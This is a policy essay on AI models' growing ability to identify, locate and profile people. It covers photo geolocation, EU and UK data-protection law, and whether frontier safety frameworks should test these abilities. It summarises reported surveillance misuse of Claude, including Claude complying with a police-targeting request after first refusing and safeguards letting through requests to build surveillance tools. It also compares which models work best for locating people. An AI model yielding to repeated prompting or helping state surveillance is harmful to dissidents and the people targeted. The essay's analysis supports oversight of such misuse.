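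Another approach edits clues that a person could also see, such as a distinctive sign in the background. *GeoCloak* (2026) argues that applying the same pixel changes to every photo leaves visible flaws. Its system chooses which minor details to edit in each photo and adds pixel changes only where they are still needed. *Not Where You Think* (2026) raises the more serious problem that pixel changes designed to fool one model may not fool another. Its system edits clues so that they point to the wrong place.

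*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports more encouraging results from changing pixels. It found that its protection largely survived software designed to remove such changes from an image. It also found that the protection remained effective against an agent that could zoom in and search the web, against several models at once, and against GPT-5.4 when it could combine three photos taken within a 25-metre radius.

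Even so, these tests can only use models that exist at the time, while a posted photo may stay online for years. Removing a street sign from the photo is likely to last longer as a defence, because future models can't read it either. But a model may find other clues, and the edited photo is no longer an accurate record of the scene. That hardly matters for a holiday selfie, but it would ruin a photo meant as evidence of what happened at a protest. Defences against eavesdropping on typing and chatbot traffic may also fail against better methods of analysis.

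### Inferred facts and pseudonyms in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It gives extra protection to sensitive information such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has extended that protection to sensitive facts that others can infer.

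In case C-184/20 (2022), the court considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online. It held that publishing the name of a spouse or partner could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the extra protection applied. In case C-252/21, decided against Meta in 2023, it held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In case C-21/23 (2024), it treated medicine orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

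An employer that used a model to infer illnesses from staff emails would therefore be handling health data, even if many of the inferences were wrong. It would need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions to do so legally. But the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so it offers less protection against a jealous former partner than against an employer. Enforcement also depends on somebody finding out about the inference.

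Pseudonymised data is harder to classify. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had removed their names and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Under a parallel law for EU institutions, the court held that pseudonymised data may count as personal data for the organisation that holds the names but not for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

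The court also held that the agency had to judge whether it could itself identify the commenters at the time it collected their comments. The agency therefore had to tell them about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

Language models complicate how this ruling applies to recipients, because a comment's content and style can reveal its author. Most of the bank's shareholders had probably published too little for a model to recognise them, but it might recognise a financial columnist among them. An unchanged file could therefore become personal data in a recipient's hands because the recipient gained access to a better model.

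The EU debated how to write this into law for much of 2026. The European Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data-protection authorities objected that defining what personal data is *not* would increase legal uncertainty. A few weeks later, a draft from the member states dropped the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

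A September draft instead kept the general definition but stated that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The position the member states agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It isn't yet law, and the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. If the final text depends on whether an organisation is "unable" to identify people, regulators will have to decide whether that word covers an organisation that could do it with a few dollars' worth of searches.

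### An intruder with a frontier model

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires organisations to consider, before releasing data as anonymous, whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public records, and willing to question people who might know more. Its examples include journalists, stalkers and estranged partners. The organisation can ignore purely theoretical risks but must consider any method that someone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost and the time it takes.

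The ICO's guidance already lists generative AI chatbots among the intruder's obvious sources, so an organisation can't dismiss them as specialist equipment. Assuming that the intruder has only ordinary skills is therefore no longer very reassuring. The ICO also advises organisations to give a method more weight as it becomes cheaper and more feasible.

For a large dataset, the guidance suggests considering the risk that an intruder could identify at least one or a few people. This makes a low success rate more serious than it looks. Wen and Li's agents repeatedly gave the same name for 3.4% of the interviews that Anthropic published. If every interview carried that risk independently, the chance of naming at least one person in a release of 100 interviews would be

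1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Some of those names may be wrong, and the guidance makes an exception for educated guesses. An intruder must have a degree of certainty that the data is about a particular person, so a lucky guess doesn't count as a disclosure. A model's answer can fall between a guess and knowledge. Fable 5.2, for example, tends to understate its confidence, so a name it rates as doubtful may be quite reliable. An organisation running the test would need to repeat its searches, check the names against other evidence and use a model that doesn't refuse.

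The result can also go out of date quickly. The ICO advises organisations to review their assessments as technology changes, but warns that they can almost never take back data once it is public. Even two months can matter, as the improvement from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 showed. The Swiss court rulings would probably have passed the test in 2023, but some might fail it now.

The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a change in UK data law in 2025. In August 2026 it published draft guidance on anonymising data for research, archiving and statistics. A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026) reports that the ICO took comments until 19 October. An organisation that can't be confident about what next year's models could infer from its data can still let approved researchers use the data in a controlled environment and withdraw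 their access if the risk grows.

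## Should frontier dangerous-capability evaluations cover these abilities?

Developers have good reason to measure how well their models identify, locate and profile people, and to publish the results. The case for withholding a model because of its score is weaker, because exposing someone usually does less damage than the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, and on some tasks anyone can download a model that does nearly as well. But the risk is real, since state security bodies already use general-purpose models to profile dissidents.

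### Why the ability deserves a test

A drop in the price of searching affects everyone who has ever posted, including people whose posts were safe when they wrote them, whereas the theft of a hospital's database mainly harms the people in it. At the prices 爱范儿 reported for investigating a named person, $1 million would cover about 3,300 investigations by professionals at $300 each, or 62,500 by an AI agent at $16 each. Lermen and colleagues name activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers as people who depend on staying anonymous.

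Exposure is also permanent, since withdrawing a model does not make a name private again once it has spread. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European anonymisation rules, similarly points out that whoever releases a dataset has to apply every protection beforehand, while the methods for identifying the people in it keep improving. Each new model can therefore be applied to everything people published before it existed.

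Researchers were slow to study these abilities. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and 92% dealt with memorised training data or cryptographic protection for conversations. Less than 8% covered leaks through AI agents, attribute inference or the gathering of scattered facts about a person. These figures don't measure how dangerous the abilities are, and researchers have since published a good deal more on inference, including Li's study of the Anthropic interviews.

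Safety frameworks have a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares twelve developers' frameworks, and its summary of the risks they cover doesn't mention surveillance or privacy for any of them. The report names unlawful surveillance as a prominent risk that gets less emphasis. But some frameworks cover more than weapons, hacking and loss of control. Google's includes harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, so there is precedent for covering harm to people's rights.

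### Surveillance with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company shut down between January and July. In some, its model Claude inferred personal traits or helped choose targets. In others, it mainly wrote software, a skill that a test of inference wouldn't measure.

The clearest case of attribute inference involved a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for the writers' locations, demographic groups and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic links the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. Anthropic banned the account in June, when the platform was still being piloted.

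A police academy student in China used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Such control could mean stopping them from petitioning officials, summoning them for coercive questioning, or closely monitoring their movements and messages. Claude had refused an earlier request for such a report but complied after further prompting. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether Claude picked out the ten people or sorted names the student supplied.

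A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number, but a different language model running on local machines writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work but didn't affect the system already in use.

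One of two linked Iranian units used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other used it to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of the requests for software.

Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. It has a commercial interest in looking vigilant and in presenting its models as powerful. It also chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Some details have outside support. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product based on a leaked brochure, and Anthropic says the capabilities in the brochure closely match what it saw. Anthropic also admits that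 its safeguards failed in several cases, which makes its account more believable because it reflects badly on the company.

There are no figures from these cases for how accurate Claude's inferences were or how much the users could have done without it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits the argument about cost, and it means the people most at risk so far are those these governments were already pursuing.

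None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so a threshold that only those models crossed would not have prevented any of the cases.

### Is the harm large enough?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the best-developed argument for keeping frameworks narrow. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) doesn't discuss re-identification, but it lists four features of risks that suit a framework, which are close to OpenAI's criteria. These are added risk beyond existing tools, severe and widespread harm, a credible path to that harm, and harm that is immediate or irreversible. Re-identification again has trouble meeting the severity criterion. The forum has in mind serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions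 of dollars. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Stalking, blackmail and outed employees could add up to a great deal of suffering without any single event on that scale.

Companies also have a practical reason to keep the list short. A framework can require a developer to stop work, and the forum wants to reserve such measures for risks that ordinary management can't handle. It adds that governments generally agree about the risks now in frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks. Surveillance is an example, since the Chinese officials in Anthropic's cases called their work "stability maintenance" and presumably didn't regard it as a harm.

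In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the main reason to think the harm could be catastrophic. He warns that a government with powerful AI might be able to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, which would be attribute inference applied to a whole population. Amodei thinks this could help an autocracy stamp out opposition before it grew, and he suggests treating some large-scale AI surveillance as a crime against humanity.

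This scenario goes far beyond the published tests, which use public posts and photographs. It assumes an AI that can break into almost any computer system and make sense of the world's private communications. Amodei also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and the essay argues for denying China advanced chips. Still, the scenario shows a weakness in measuring severity by deaths and financial losses, since a population too frightened to organise a protest might suffer neither, at least at first. Anthropic's policy could cover such a case more easily than OpenAI's numerical threshold because it describes severity in words.

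The severity argument therefore works well against a formal category for stalking or doxxing, but less well against one for mass surveillance. A developer that wanted a mass-surveillance category would need different tests from most of those described so far, because a model's ability to work out where one selfie was taken is weak evidence of whether it could correctly sort ten million people by political loyalty.

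### Legitimate uses and the lack of a clear threshold

If developers suppressed models' ability to recognise places, people with legitimate uses for it would lose it too. *Le Monde* found the French aircraft carrier by connecting a jogger's public post to a ship, much as a hostile intelligence service might have done. Investigators such as those at Bellingcat locate photographs to check claims about wars and crimes. A blind person might ask a model to describe where a relative took a holiday picture.

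Dangerous and useful abilities overlap in other fields too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the biological skills that help to discover drugs could also help someone make a weapon, and frameworks cover biology anyway. Testing for an ability doesn't stop people from using it well, so the overlap is a stronger objection to restricting the ability than to testing for it.

The argument against relying on capability scores is especially strong for these abilities because the same inference can be acceptable or abusive depending on who makes it and about whom. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The models would need nearly the same skills for both, so a capability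 score can't separate them, and Anthropic relied on a restriction in its contract instead.

Setting a threshold is another problem. In biology, a developer can ask whether a model would let people with basic training make a weapon they couldn't have made before, but re-identification has no equivalent step. In the tests by Lermen and colleagues, recall at the same precision was far higher on Hacker News than in Reddit's film forums, so whether a model crosses a threshold could depend on who is in the test.

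But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically don't set explicit numerical limits for other risks either. Developers could also borrow a few thresholds from the law, such as the 564-metre radius that California uses to define precise location. A developer could recruit volunteers with little public writing, then measure how many of their homes a model places within that radius, at what precision and cost. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would at least stay the same from one model to the next.

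### Open-weight models and published scores

Holding back a commercial model may protect nobody if a searcher can switch to an open-weight one. Results from Anthropic and from Desai and colleagues show that this is truer for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Best commercial model tested | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| Median error in finding a home from a week of tweets | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
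| Conference reviews attributed to the right person | 55% | 5% |

Someone who had to switch from Mythos Preview to Kimi K3 would still locate about 70% as many photographs to within a kilometre. The gap in naming reviewers is much wider, but that study tested only one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a stronger one might narrow it.

Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen banned or frustrated users move to open-source models. The system in Mali ran on local models from the start, which suggests that its builder found them good enough to write dossiers.

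Whether this defeats the case for a threshold depends on what a developer compares its model with. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model either with a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does with what people could do using the tools of 2021, or with whatever is available now. Current models clearly add risk by the first standard, but a model only slightly better than Kimi K3 adds almost none by the second.

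The forum sees drawbacks to both standards. A company that sticks to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors. But if every company uses the moving standard, risk can rise gradually without any one company being responsible for a large increase. If five successive releases each found 10% more people than the one before, the total increase would be 61%, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed little.

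Even a temporary gap is useful, because if open-weight models take a year to catch up, websites, courts and users have a year to adapt. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually and calls for research into safeguards that would work on open-weight models.

Another worry is that publishing the scores might help the wrong people. Lermen and colleagues considered this and decided to publish because any moderately sophisticated attacker could already do the same, while most users didn't know about the danger. The threat report supports their reasoning, since state bodies in at least three countries had found surveillance uses for Claude before Anthropic published its scores.

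A ranking of models is more useful to an attacker than a general warning. A banned user can learn from Anthropic's results that Kimi K3 is a fairly good substitute when trying to locate people. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the trend and sharing scores for individual open-weight models privately with regulators. But this would make the results harder for outside researchers to check, and anyone with a few hundred photographs can compare the models for themselves.

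### One category or several?

A single category for "inferring secrets from incidental signals" would group threats that differ in what the searcher needs and how much a frontier model helps.

| Signal | What the searcher needs | Main source of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and photographs | The post itself | General-purpose model |
| Writing style | A text, usually by someone who has published a lot | General-purpose model |
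| Motion readings | An app, a web page or a game server that receives them | Specialised classifier |
| Typing sounds | A recording of the victim typing | Specialised classifier, with a language model to correct errors |
| Encrypted chatbot traffic | A position on the network | Specialised classifier |

An attacker can analyse a million public posts remotely, but to recover what people type from the sound of their keyboards, they need a recording of each victim, and the results may be poor if the keyboard is unfamiliar. This limits how many people one attacker can reach. An intelligence service that already intercepts calls is an exception because it has the recordings. Its main limit is the labour of analysing them, which AI reduces.

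The defences differ too. Chatbot companies reduced the traffic leak by padding their messages, and meeting software can suppress typing sounds, but no comparable fix exists for a photograph that someone posted ten years ago.

It makes more sense to have one set of tests that directly measures whether a model can identify, locate and profile people from text and images, and another that measures whether it can build surveillance tools that use typing sounds, motion readings and encrypted traffic. The second set could be added to existing hacking evaluations, which already measure whether a model can write harmful software. The cases in Mali and Iran are a good reason to include it, since a model that is bad at guessing where strangers live could still be very good at building surveillance tools for secret police.

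Voice doesn't fit neatly into either group. General-purpose models can reliably infer little from a speaker's voice except gender, so a brief check of each new model would probably be enough for now.

### What would a result trigger?

A developer could respond to these abilities in three main ways, and a high score would lead to something different under each.

| Option | What a high score would trigger | Whom the option binds |
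|---|---|---|
| A formal threshold | Safeguards or a delay before release | The developer that adopts it |
| Regular measurement and reporting | A public result that others can act on | Nobody directly |
| Privacy law and usage policy | Nothing until someone misuses the model | Users and the organisations they work for |

A formal threshold has the most force because it would oblige a developer to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, and would make that result hard to ignore. But the safeguards it triggered would have trouble telling a stalker's request from a recruiter's. To prevent the cases in Anthropic's report, the threshold would also have had to restrict the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which many people use for ordinary work. Delaying a release makes most sense if the new model is far better than anything people can already download, as Fable 5.2 was at naming reviewers.

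Even a strict threshold for public release wouldn't determine what a government customer could do under a private contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military then ended its $200 million contract with Anthropic and ordered its other contractors to stop using the company's products, according to EFF.

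EFF concludes that privacy shouldn't depend on negotiations between technology companies and the government. It welcomes executives who refuse to help with surveillance, but argues that Congress and the courts should set and enforce the limits. Amodei has agreed that this is Congress's job. A law would have an important advantage over any company's threshold because it would apply no matter which model an agency used, including an open-weight one.

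But American law now allows much of what these groups fear. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes that some uses of AI may be widely unpopular but fully legal. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole, but it failed in the Senate. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaching the constitution, and that until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, makes much the same argument about building profiles of millions of people.

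In a brief introduced by their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT support Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. They argue that Anthropic's push for strict limits is critical because existing law doesn't adequately protect Americans from AI surveillance and enforcement is weak. The two groups and EFF want similar laws but put different weight on what companies should do until those laws exist.

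The law also offers the least protection where the abuse is worst. Mali required a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, but Anthropic reports that the consultant designed the system to get around this requirement. Usage policies are similarly weak. Every surveillance operation in the threat report broke Anthropic's rules, and the company could ban the accounts only after noticing them.

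Regular measurement wouldn't stop any of these users either, but it would give other people information they could act on. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, organisations following European anonymisation guidelines should consider foreseeable advances in technology before treating data as anonymous, and should treat it as personal again if the risk of re-identification later becomes significant. A hospital or a court can't easily work out what the newest models could infer from its records. Yearly scores on the same kinds of text would help it decide whether to publish the records. A forum could use the scores to decide whether to keep old posts open to bulk copying.

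The main weakness of voluntary evaluations is that nobody has to respond to the results, and a developer can drop the tests when the results become embarrassing. Anthropic ran its September evaluations voluntarily and has set no date for the next ones. Developers could partly fix this by committing to a schedule and letting outsiders run some of the tests.

Developers could also name in advance a result that would make them reconsider a release, such as a model that correctly identifies several times as many ordinary people as any open-weight model can. The Frontier Model Forum expects frameworks to add new risks as evidence builds up, and says its four features can help developers decide which ones to add. Without regular measurements, a developer would have little evidence for deciding whether to add surveillance.
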